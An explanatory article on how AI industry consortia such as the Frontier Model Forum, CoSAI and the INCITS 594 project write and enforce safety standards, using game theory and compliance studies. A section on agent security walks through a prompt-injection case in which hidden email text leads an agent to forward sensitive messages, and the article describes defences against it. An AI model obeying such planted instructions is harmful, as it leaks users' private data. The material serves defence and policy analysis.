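# Industry Consortia for AI Safety and Security Standards

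## What an industry safety standard is and why rivals might write one

An industry safety standard is a written set of rules that companies in one line of business follow so that their products or operations do less harm. Toys, electrical appliances, food plants and nuclear power stations all have them. Governments write some of these rules, but competitors write many others through joint bodies that they fund. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same. Their joint bodies include the Frontier Model Forum, the Coalition for Secure AI, the Appia Foundation and the Open Secure AI Alliance, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

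The difficulty is that a safety rule costs money to follow, the firms that write it compete with one another, and usually none of them can order the others to comply.

### The vocabulary

A **consortium** is an organization that companies, often competitors, set up and pay for to do joint work such as writing specifications. For example, the companies that developed the USB specification, which many phones use for charging, founded the USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF), a non-profit corporation that runs compliance workshops and promotes products that pass its tests.

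A **formal standards body** is a nationally or internationally recognised organisation that issues standards by consensus. One example is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, whose ISO 22000 standard covers food safety management for businesses such as dairies and bakeries. Countries vote on such standards through their national bodies, and each country has one vote regardless of the size of its economy, according to the *Glossary* of StandardsPortal.org.

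The first wave of consortia formed in about 1987, according to ConsortiumInfo.org's *What is a SSO?*, because technology firms had come to think the formal standards bodies were too slow and too committed to hearing every interest group. The new groups admitted almost anyone in principle but recruited companies with a commercial stake, and end users seldom took part, so the firms gained speed but lost some legitimacy. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, argued at a panel in India in February 2026 that formal bodies are open by definition and so have a credibility that industry alone often lacks (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, 2026).

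A **specification** is a written set of requirements precise enough to check a product or practice against. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test this, but lets the maker choose the material. A design standard requires copper pipe of a given gauge and diameter.

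AI has few equivalents of the pressure test. Rebecca Weiss of ML Commons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, told the Indian panel that a benchmark consists of a taxonomy, a data set and a system for judging the answers. The result is an estimate of how likely a risky behaviour is under stated conditions. Whoever deploys the AI system still has to decide whether that likelihood is low enough.

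**Conformity assessment** means checking whether a product, process or company meets a standard. Either the company or an outsider can do the checking. American law, for instance, requires independent laboratories to test children's products. Carnahan and Phelps regard a supplier's own declaration as suitable where a failure would do little damage, or where the declaration is backed by penalties and recalls. They also warn that a check is only as good as the standard used, since checking a coffee pot against a standard for its cord gives the buyer no information about its heating element.

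**Certification** is a written statement by an independent assessor that a product or organisation meets a standard. A refrigerator needs it to carry the Energy Star label. Different organisations usually write the standard and issue the certificates. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page says that ISO does not issue certificates and that companies wanting one should go to an outside certification body.

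### Compatibility and safety

Much of the success of industry standards comes from compatibility standards, which let one company's product work with another's. Sony released its first Betamax video recorder in 1975, and JVC followed with VHS a year later. For years rental shops had to stock each film in both formats, which held back both the shops and the makers of recorders, until Sony gave in and began selling VHS machines in 1988. Rivals may fight bitterly over whose format wins, but once they settle on one, each gains by following it, and a firm that departs from it mostly hurts itself.

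The economics of a safety standard are different, because the firm that follows it bears the cost while part of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Etienne Chaponniere, who runs technical standards at the chip maker Qualcomm, told the Indian panel that a telecom company cannot ship a product that fails to comply with a standard, because the product would not connect to anything. AI safety standards, he said, typically arrive after the products are already on sale.

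The political scientists Abbott and Snidal, in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, contrast coordination problems, in which everyone wants to match everyone else, with prisoners' dilemmas. In a prisoners' dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. USB and VHS addressed coordination problems, so their record is weak evidence that AI companies will follow a common safety rule.

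### Two firms and a practice that costs 4

In a simple example, two firms each decide whether to adopt a safety practice that costs 4. An accident at either firm costs each of them 10, because customers and regulators lose trust in the whole industry. The practice lowers a firm's probability of an accident from 0.5 to 0.2.

If neither firm adopts the practice, each expects to lose 5 from its own accidents and 5 from its rival's, for a total of 10. If both adopt it, each expects to lose 2 from its own accidents and 2 from its rival's, and pays 4 for the practice, for a total of 8. If only one adopts it, each expects to lose 7 from accidents, 2 from the adopter's and 5 from the other firm's. The adopter also pays 4, which brings its total to 11.

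| | Firm B adopts | Firm B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A adopts** | A bears 8, B bears 8 | A bears 11, B bears 7 |
| **Firm A declines** | A bears 7, B bears 11 | A bears 10, B bears 10 |

If firm B adopts the practice, firm A bears 8 by adopting it and 7 by declining. If B declines, A bears 11 by adopting and 10 by declining. A saves 1 by declining whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore decline and bear 10 each, when each would have borne 8 if both had adopted. One firm's adoption costs 4 and is worth 6 to the two firms together, but the firm that pays for it gets only 3 of the 6. A firm that gains from others' safety spending without paying for its own is called a free rider.

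Any penalty above 1 for declining reverses the choice. With a penalty of 1.5, declining costs 8.5 if the rival adopts and 11.5 if it does not, and adopting is cheaper in both cases. Both firms therefore adopt, and neither pays the penalty. A reward above 1 for adopting would have the same effect. A firm weighs the penalty it expects, so the odds of detection matter as much as the size of the penalty. If inspectors catch only one non-adopter in four, the penalty has to exceed 4.

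The example assumes that a rival's accident hurts a firm as much as its own. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind made a similar point about AI to the Indian panel, saying that some precautions against extreme risks are "quite costly" and that a safety incident would be the worst thing for adoption of the technology. But a rival's accident can also bring a firm new customers. If the other firm's loss from an accident were less than about 3.3 instead of 10, the two firms would not gain even from joint adoption, so they would have no reason to write the standard. The example also leaves out harm to everyone else, so a rule that suits both firms may still be laxer than the public would choose.

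### Why groups fail, and when they don't

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the general argument in the 1960s. Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, says it soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson's later summary, *collective action* (2008), uses the example of a farmer whose crop would sell for more under a tariff. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and his dues alone would make little difference to whether the lobbying succeeds. A rational, self-interested farmer therefore does not pay, and the farmers' shared interest is not enough to fund the lobbying.

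Olson identified two ways to overcome this problem, and the first is to have few firms. Two large firms can each see the effect of what the other does, so they have reason to bargain until they reach the outcome that is best for both. The pair in the example could do the same if they deal with each other repeatedly and each can tell whether the other has adopted the standard. Conditions for this look fairly favourable among the handful of leading frontier AI developers, but not among the far more numerous companies that build products on their models.

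The other solution is what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or punishments that each member receives depending on whether they have contributed. For example, trade unions made membership a condition of employment, and medical and legal associations offer their members certification, referrals and insurance.

Olson also noticed that unequal stakes lead to what he called the "exploitation of the great by the small". Suppose that firm A is larger and loses 20 from any accident, while B still loses 10. Adopting then saves A 6 and costs it 4, so A adopts regardless of what B does. B would save only 3, so it free-rides on A's adoption. A dominant company may therefore fund safety work that benefits everyone without persuading its smaller rivals to do the same.

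A company's security can also depend on how careful other companies are, which *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) illustrates with airline baggage. In December 1988 terrorists checked a bag containing a bomb onto a flight from Malta, where security was minimal. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again at London, where it went onto Pan Am flight 103. Neither airport inspected it because each assumed the airport of origin had done so. The aircraft exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland. An airline that screens its own bags carefully is still exposed to bags from careless airlines, so it gains less from being careful.

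In such cases each firm's best choice can depend on what it expects the others to do. Suppose, in the two-firm example, that the practice costs 2 and that a second accident adds no further damage, since a firm can lose its good name only once. Adopting the practice then lowers a firm's total loss from 6 to 5.6 if its rival also adopts, but raises it from 7.5 to 8 if its rival does not. Each firm will therefore do what it expects its rival to do, so it is stable for both to adopt or for neither to. Heal and Kunreuther show that a sufficient group of early investors can tip all the other firms from the worse outcome, where nobody adopts, to the better one, where everybody does.

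Where tipping is possible, a consortium may need only credible promises from a few leading firms. If the practice is expensive (between 2.4 and 3.9 in this version), the firms are back in the dilemma and promises do not help. It is unclear which case describes frontier AI, though Barnhart's remark about cost points towards the dilemma. In an earlier article, also called *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) examined remedies that include insurance, liability, fines, subsidies, regulation and third-party inspection. A consortium can arrange inspections by itself, but it needs an insurer, a court or a government for most of the other remedies.

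### Reputation as a club good

If a penalty is hard to arrange, a reward may work instead. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, by Prakash and Potoski, analyses voluntary environmental programmes as clubs in the economist's sense, meaning groups whose members share a benefit from which they can exclude everyone else. Members bear the expense of doing more than the law requires, and membership gives them a better reputation with regulators, customers and neighbours. In the two-firm example, both firms would join if that reputation were worth more than 1 to each.

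The main case in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) is ISO 14001, a standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. ISO launched it in 1996, and within several years nearly 50,000 facilities in 118 countries had joined. Potoski and Prakash put the initial cost of setting up a management system and having an outsider audit it at between $25,000 and over $100,000 per facility. They compared certified with uncertified plants among some 3,700 American facilities that fall under the Clean Air Act, and found that joining reduced the time a plant spent in breach of government regulations. Better-run plants may be the ones that join, but the result held after they controlled for each plant's past record and tried to correct for self-selection. They had no direct evidence of why the programme worked, and could only conjecture that its reputation encouraged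 plants to make the effort and that the audits made sure they followed the standard.

Other programmes have done worse, and Prakash and Potoski say that some are mere public relations. A member firm can still benefit from a programme's good name without doing the work it requires, a worry raised by research on the chemical industry's own programme. Prakash and Potoski's remedy is outside auditing, compulsory disclosure of the findings, and sanctions for firms that shirk. A club therefore still needs enforcement, but it can enforce its rules by threatening to take away the badge.

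If every firm joins a club, membership no longer distinguishes anyone, as Potoski and Prakash concede in a footnote. Growing membership dilutes a club's reputation but increases its public benefit, a tension that Van 't Veld and Kotchen model in *Green Clubs* (2010). Strict entry rules protect the reputation but keep members out. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash studied programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can reward members with relief from regulation. Yet the programmes with the most generous relief tended to have the fewest members, which Coglianese and Nash attributed to the way the agency designed them. The problem is acute for an AI safety standard because its drafters want every frontier developer to join, and membership that all of them share cannot help any one of them win business from another.

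### Other reasons to join

Customers can push a company to adopt a standard by refusing to buy from it otherwise. Ford, for example, has required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. AI companies report milder pressure from customers. Esther Tetruashvily, who leads OpenAI's work on standards, told the Indian panel that business customers have their own risk controls and struggle to match them to OpenAI's. The company had recently obtained a certificate for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI risk. Lee Wan Sie of the Singapore government pointed out that no law required this, and thought OpenAI did it to stand out from competitors. Vendors also often join a standards group at the most expensive level to advertise their commitment to a technology, according to ConsortiumInfo.org's *Value Propositions, Roles and Strategies*, but this kind of membership doesn't show that they follow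 any safety rule.

Companies may also hope to forestall regulation, since a credible private rule weakens the case for a public one. AI companies now partly hope to fill in regulation that already exists, because whoever writes the standard may end up supplying the content of the law. Barnhart observed that lawmakers have referred to standards nobody has yet written, which has made standards a priority for Google DeepMind. Meserole added that some American states require frontier developers to have a safety framework without specifying its contents.

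A less creditable motive is to raise rivals' costs. Prakash and Potoski mention the charge that complex environmental regulations can protect established firms from new competitors, and a private standard can work the same way. A $100,000 audit costs 0.1 per cent of revenue for a business with sales of $100 million, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $1 million. Chaponniere argued the opposite, that a start-up without the staff to develop its own risk management can follow a standard that others have written. Both effects occur, and which is larger depends on how much of the cost is fixed and who took part in the drafting. The risk that a standard will raise rivals' costs is one reason agreements on rules between competitors can raise antitrust concerns.

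Security gives rivals a motive to cooperate that ordinary product safety lacks, because they face the same attackers. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service that gets into one AI company can try the same method on the next. The first victim loses little by warning the others, apart from some embarrassment, and may spare them serious harm. Rivals can therefore agree to share warnings more easily than they can agree to take expensive precautions, and their success at sharing warnings is weak evidence that they will pay for the precautions.

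A firm's motives for joining also matter after it has joined. Delmas and Keller (2005) studied voluntary programmes that do not punish free riding and asked whether a firm's reasons for entering affect how likely it is to free ride. A company that wanted public credit for membership gets it on the first day, while one whose largest customer inspects the work the programme requires has to keep doing it.

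### From a published document to less harm

Announcements about standards tend to conflate publication, adoption, compliance, and effectiveness, which can come years apart. Publication means the document exists, adoption means firms declare that they follow it, and compliance means they do what it requires. Effectiveness is how much the standard reduces harm. Each can occur without the next. For example, a company can adopt a rule in good faith but fail to carry it out, or comply fully with a rule that addresses the wrong danger.

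According to Carnahan and Phelps, an auditor for a management standard such as ISO 42001 compares an organisation's documented policies and procedures with the requirements, then checks whether the organisation has put them into effect. A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has adopted the standard and complies with it to some degree, but it does not measure how often the company's models cause harm.

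Five questions help to tell how far along this path a standard has come:

1. Who writes the rules?
2. Who must follow them?
3. Who checks?
4. What happens to a firm that does not comply?
5. What evidence is there that harm fell?

The answers about checking and consequences together determine the expected penalty, which had to exceed 1 in the two-firm example. The answers about authorship and coverage show whether the rule reaches the firms most likely to cause an accident or mainly those that were already careful.

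Evidence that harm fell is the hardest to get, especially for rare disasters. Suppose a practice cuts a firm's yearly chance of a serious accident from 0.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a large improvement. The chance that ten firms would have no accidents in ten years is about 61 per cent without the practice and 82 per cent with it, so a decade without accidents would be weak evidence that the practice works. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are usually far more common than accidents, so an industry that records them can learn whether its rules work without waiting for a disaster.

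## The Frontier Model Forum and its move towards a formal standard

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. Since then the Forum has written guidance, opened a private channel for members to warn one another of dangers, and backed a project to turn the companies' safety practices into a formal American standard.

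### Members and money

The Frontier Model Forum still had six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, named them in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum's home page names only the four founders. Either the page shows only founders or the other two members, Amazon and Meta, have left since the testimony, though the Forum's news list announced no departures through the end of July.

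The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit. It has 501(c)(6) status, which US tax law gives to trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such groups may lobby for the shared interests of a line of business, but the Forum has a policy against lobbying. According to Meserole, it had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security by June 2026.

Most of the Forum's output is written guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects from biological weapons to measuring computing power. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. These words rightly signal that the guidance is tentative, since the field is young, but they also mean that a company can ignore a brief without breaking any rule.

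### How members share warnings

In March 2025 the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains how it works. Whatever a company shares must belong to one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the poisoning of training data.
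- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A company might share who the attackers are, which route they took or what technical traces they left.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control.

Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest subject for companies to discuss with each other, because a company that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead it is.

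The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a warning. It lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems. For example, if one member warns the others about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, a second member may try it on its own model and train a filter to catch it, but its sales staff may not use it to win a customer from the first.

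The Forum built what it calls legal and technical architecture to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The narrow categories and the list of uses help with all three. Rivals who tell each other about prices or product plans risk breaking antitrust law, and an exchange confined to jailbreaks and attackers is less likely to involve either subject.

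In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, such as questions that either a biologist or a would-be poisoner might ask. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

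The Forum did not disclose how many warnings members had sent, how many came from each company, how quickly they arrived or how many flaws the recipients fixed. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or whether one or two do while the rest only receive warnings. Since the agreement is voluntary, a member can free-ride in this way without breaking any rule. The Forum has good reasons to keep the jailbreaks secret, but publishing a yearly count of warnings would not help attackers.

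The agreement could in principle collect near misses. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event. It argues that near misses belong mainly in the voluntary channel, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and aviation and nuclear power have faced the same problem. It also suits the members, because the record of near misses stays with the companies whose conduct it would reveal. (The Open Secure AI Alliance has its own proposal for sharing incidents, called SAFE.)

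The Forum plans to try the exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Wider coverage would help because a jailbreak that six companies have fixed may still work on a seventh company's model.

### An attacker in common

In April 2026, three of the members (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet) announced that they would use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank.

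The copying technique is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. The student gains much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost, and the developer doesn't have to break into any computer. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but the companies object to rivals who do it on an industrial scale in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese firms in February 2026.

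Meserole treats distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the student model acquires the teacher model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the developer then releases the student model openly, anyone can use those capabilities without safeguards.

Companies share information more easily when they face the same attacker, mainly because they are themselves the victims. Many of these Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones, so each successful copy may take customers from an American developer. An unsafe model, by contrast, can do most of its damage to people who are not customers of any Forum member.

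The company that sends a warning also benefits from it. If OpenAI blocks a copier, the copier can turn to Google's Gemini, and a cheap model distilled from Gemini competes with ChatGPT too. OpenAI is therefore better off if Google is good at spotting copiers, even if Google never sends a warning back. So the plan is weak evidence that the same companies would accept a rule that hurt their business, such as having to delay a release until they had finished certain tests.

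Even so, the lawyers are nervous about antitrust law. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break it, but FDD notes that they excluded information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Evidence of distillation can include large amounts of data about users. Meserole called for clear guidance on what companies may share and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing AI threats in July 2025, but in February 2026 an official said there was no timeline for it.

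### Advice on securing AI agents

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which the Frontier Model Forum published on 3 June 2026, illustrates its guidance. An AI agent is a system that acts on a user's behalf with software tools, for example by reading and sending email. The Forum based the paper on discussions with security experts among its members and elsewhere.

Much of the brief concerns prompt injection, an attack that exploits the lack of a clear separation between an agent's instructions and the material it reads. For example, a stranger sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward sensitive messages from the inbox. When the agent reads the email, it treats the hidden text as an instruction and follows it. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, the false instruction can persist long after the user has deleted the email.

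The Forum describes several places to put a defence. Some developers train the model to prioritise the system operator's instructions over anything in a web page or an email. Others add classifiers, separate models that flag likely attacks. Both make a successful attack less likely but guarantee nothing. Fixed limits outside the model are more dependable because they hold even when an attacker has fooled the model. For example, an operator can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can reach only certain files and network addresses.

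A design called CaMeL goes further by turning the user's request into a small program and running it through an interpreter that tracks where every piece of data came from. Text from a stranger's email then cannot silently become a command. Some developers also keep directories of vetted outside tools for agents to use, and an operator can test any other tool in a sandbox before giving it real data.

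The simplest and most useful idea in the brief is what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The email attack needs all three, so it fails if the agent reads only mail from trusted senders, cannot see the sensitive messages or can write only to approved addresses. Meta has proposed a rule that no agent should have all three at once.

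An auditor could check a rule like that, but the Forum presents the ban only as "one proposed mitigation" that "may be beneficial for use cases deemed higher risk", and advises those who deploy agents to weigh security against usability. The company that sells the agent decides whether the risk is high and whether the ban is worth the inconvenience. Elsewhere the brief reports what "some developers" do and what others "can" or "may" do. A member could therefore release an email agent with the whole trifecta without contradicting the brief.

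The Forum calls the brief a "preliminary overview", and there is a case for caution. Defences against prompt injection are immature, a ban on the trifecta would severely limit some useful products, and the Forum notes that many agent security problems have no standard tests. But the brief assigns no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for ignoring it, so its effect depends on whether engineers find it helpful.

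### From company policies to INCITS 594

The Frontier Model Forum is also working towards a formal standard, building on the safety frameworks that AI companies have published. These frameworks describe how each company intends to manage catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve major developers had published one by April 2025, when the Forum began a series of technical reports comparing how companies assess dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and choose safeguards.

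The work then moved outside the Forum to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a formal standards body accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Its project INCITS 594 is titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the distinct risks they may pose to public safety and security, such as advanced cyberattacks or biological threats. The framework is meant to cover the whole cycle of risk management. Ordinary harms such as biased hiring software appear to fall outside its scope.

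Participation is open, whereas the Forum is limited to member companies. On 16 June 2026 ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. Under its general procedure, ANSI also gives interested parties 30 days from the notice of a new project to comment or ask for more information. Open participation does not guarantee balance, because drafting takes months of expert time, which a company with a standards department can spare more easily than a charity can.

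The project is at an early stage. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the programme for a July conference, called it a "newly approved framework". This almost certainly means that INCITS had approved the start of work, because only six weeks earlier INCITS had been recruiting people to write the standard. The designation is still INCITS 594-202x, with the last digit of the year not filled in. ANSI's announcements give no date for a draft, a public review or a final vote.

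The Forum has clearly influenced the project. Meserole endorsed it in ANSI's announcement and chaired the July panel on it, whose other members came from Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The framework also draws on the risk management processes that leading developers have published. Starting from existing practice makes the companies more likely to adopt the standard, but it also risks producing one that only describes what they already do, in which case adoption would change nothing.

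One way to avoid this is to borrow from industries with a longer record. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, looking for gaps, conflicts and ways each could improve the other.

The standard will be hard to write. According to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), a report on the July conference, speakers discussed how to make standards abstract enough to last. A requirement to "assess dangerous capabilities before release" would last for decades, but almost any test would satisfy it. If the standard instead set a maximum score on a named benchmark, compliance would be easy to check, but the requirement would soon be out of date. Meserole testified in June that many public cybersecurity benchmarks were nearly useless for measuring progress because models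 scored so highly on them, and that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used one.

The speakers also considered how threat modelling and capability thresholds could replace accident data that does not exist yet, and how to assess conformity when a system keeps changing. A developer may retrain its model a month after an assessment, so its certificate could go out of date sooner than one for a pressure-tested pipe, which holds until the pipe corrodes.

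INCITS 594 would still be voluntary once finished, and would gain force only if a law, a customer's contract or an insurer's policy referred to it. A law is probably the most likely of these, because some American states already require frontier developers to have a safety framework but largely let each developer decide how demanding it is. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

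### The government's larger consortium

NIST took the opposite approach to membership when it launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including companies, universities, civil society groups and state and local governments. The Forum joined as a founding member. NIST housed the consortium under the government's AI Safety Institute and asked it to help develop guidelines for testing models, managing risk and labelling synthetic content. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

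A body of this size can claim to represent far more people than six companies can, but it is poorly suited to sharing confidential information. No developer will describe an unpatched jailbreak to 200 organisations. This contrast appears in the best study so far of whether AI companies keep their voluntary promises.

### Do developers keep voluntary promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores,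 and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13 per cent. The worst results concerned the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. The companies averaged 17 per cent on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section of the study gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which must be a slip. No company got more than two of the three points available, so five companies with points could not have lifted the average of 16 above 20.8 per cent.)

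These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it gets zero. Secrecy about security measures can be sensible, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two points out of three, so their competitors could presumably disclose something. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies carried them out.

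The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The study cannot show that the Forum caused the difference, because its members include some of the world's richest companies and were all among the first seven to sign. The other early signatory, a smaller company called Inflection, scored only 37 per cent, which suggests that signing early was not enough. Membership also earned points directly. All 16 companies got credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they were in the NIST consortium, but the study found no clear evidence that members shared information about risks there. Only seven companies got a separate point for belonging to a forum whose members do share it, most of them through the Frontier Model Forum. That point was one of 30, worth about 3 percentage points, so it explains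 little of the gap.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to establish what each document commits its company to do. This matters because INCITS 594 will build on such documents and lawmakers have begun to use them in reporting requirements. The assessment covers only commitments, so a company can score well and still fail to follow its own framework.

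An older and much smaller exercise came closer to testing companies' conduct. The companies had promised the American and British governments that they would have ways for outsiders to report security flaws. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* reviewed their procedures as of February 2024 and tested them by sending in reports. Google scored 20 out of 20, Anthropic 13, Amazon 6 and IBM 5, though all four had made the promise. One person with an email account could run the test, and a consortium could repeat it on its members every year and publish the results.

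## The Coalition for Secure AI and drafting on a shared platform

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum also sponsor a larger consortium, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which drafts its guidance in public and accepts contributions from anyone. CoSAI relies on a **host organisation**, a neutral non-profit that supplies a consortium with legal rules, drafting tools and staff. Its host is OASIS Open, an international standards consortium. Another large host is the Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Its ready-made agreements can cut the time to set up a new body from months to days, according to David Rudin, a lawyer at Microsoft, in the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation Celebrates 10 Years of High-Impact Open Standards Innovation* (2025).

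### What a host supplies

A host organization settles in advance the questions that companies would otherwise raise about a rival's standard. If Google offered its rivals a security standard it had written, for example, Microsoft's lawyers would want to know who owned the text, whether Google held patents on the methods in it, and whether Google could rewrite it the next year to suit its own products.

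Each project starts with a charter that sets its scope. Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), members can later clarify or narrow the scope but cannot widen it, probably because of patents. Every company on a project's governing board promises not to enforce its patents against products that implement a specification the board has approved within that scope, so a wider scope would extend the promise beyond what the company agreed to.

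The promise prevents a company from getting its patented method into a standard, waiting for rivals to adopt it and then demanding royalties. A company that leaves the board remains bound for any draft the board approved more than seven days before it left. Contributors without a board seat make a promise that covers only their own contributions. Copyright is simpler because contributors release their text and code under open licences that let anyone reuse them.

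The board members' promise protects only products that comply with every mandatory part of the specification, so it also slightly rewards compliance. In the two-firm example, adopting the safety practice cost each firm 1 more than it saved. If patent royalties made up 1.5 of each firm's cost, removing them through the promise would lead both firms to adopt the practice. But most of the burden of securing an AI system is probably staff time and inconvenience to users, which a host cannot reduce much.

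OASIS also requires projects to keep their discussions, drafts and decisions on tools that the public can see. The drafts sit in repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and version control software records each change with its author and date. Nobody may delete a contribution. A company that suspects a rival of slipping in a favourable clause can look up who proposed it and what others said, though not what the rival's staff discussed among themselves beforehand. (The Open Secure AI Alliance has likewise posted its draft of SAFE, an incident-sharing scheme, in a public repository, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*.)

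The board can approve a specification only after 14 days' notice and by a special majority vote. OASIS Open's *Special Majority* defines this as at least two-thirds of voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against. On a board of twelve, approval therefore needs the votes of at least eight companies, and any four can block it.

Finally, a host supplies a route to the formal standards bodies. Once the board has received three statements from users of a specification, it can nominate the specification as an OASIS Standard. After public review and final approval, the project can seek to have it submitted to bodies such as ISO.

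### A second host with a menu of rules

The Joint Development Foundation lets each project choose more of its own rules. By June 2025 it had set up 36 standards collaborations, and it has since begun hosting the Appia Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its terms appear in its agreement for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes specifications for tracing where a photo or video came from. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic made up C2PA's first steering committee. The Joint Development Foundation announced a revised agreement in June 2025, so newer projects may have somewhat different terms.

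| | OASIS Open Projects | Joint Development Foundation, as C2PA uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes on the final text** | One per sponsor, plus at least one technical expert | One per steering member |
| **Majority needed** | Two-thirds in favour, no more than a quarter against | Three-quarters of active steering members, if they cannot reach consensus |
| **Public access to drafts** | Always | Only if the members approve |
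| **Patents** | One policy for all projects | Each working group picks one of four policies, or none |
| **Condition for submission to a formal body** | Three statements of use and approval as an OASIS Standard | Approval by the steering committee |

C2PA's technical group chose a royalty-free patent policy, but a member can exclude specific patents by giving notice before final approval. The members also decide where to publish a finished specification, and may keep it to themselves. The Foundation's rules therefore suit companies that want to settle their differences before customers see a draft. OASIS's rules are better for a consortium that needs outsiders to trust its drafting. Neither set of rules suits warnings about unpatched flaws, because OASIS would publish them and the Foundation treats members' disclosures as non-confidential, even though it restricts public disclosure.

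The Foundation has the quicker route to a formal standard. In May 2020 it gained the right to submit specifications directly to the joint technical committee of ISO and the IEC, according to the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation Adds a Path for Formal International Standardization* (2020). ToIP's *Summary JTC1 PAS process within ISO*, a guide from another Linux Foundation project, describes a 12-week ballot and an eight-week translation period, so a consortium's document can become an international standard about five months after the ballot opens. Six documents had done so by June 2025.

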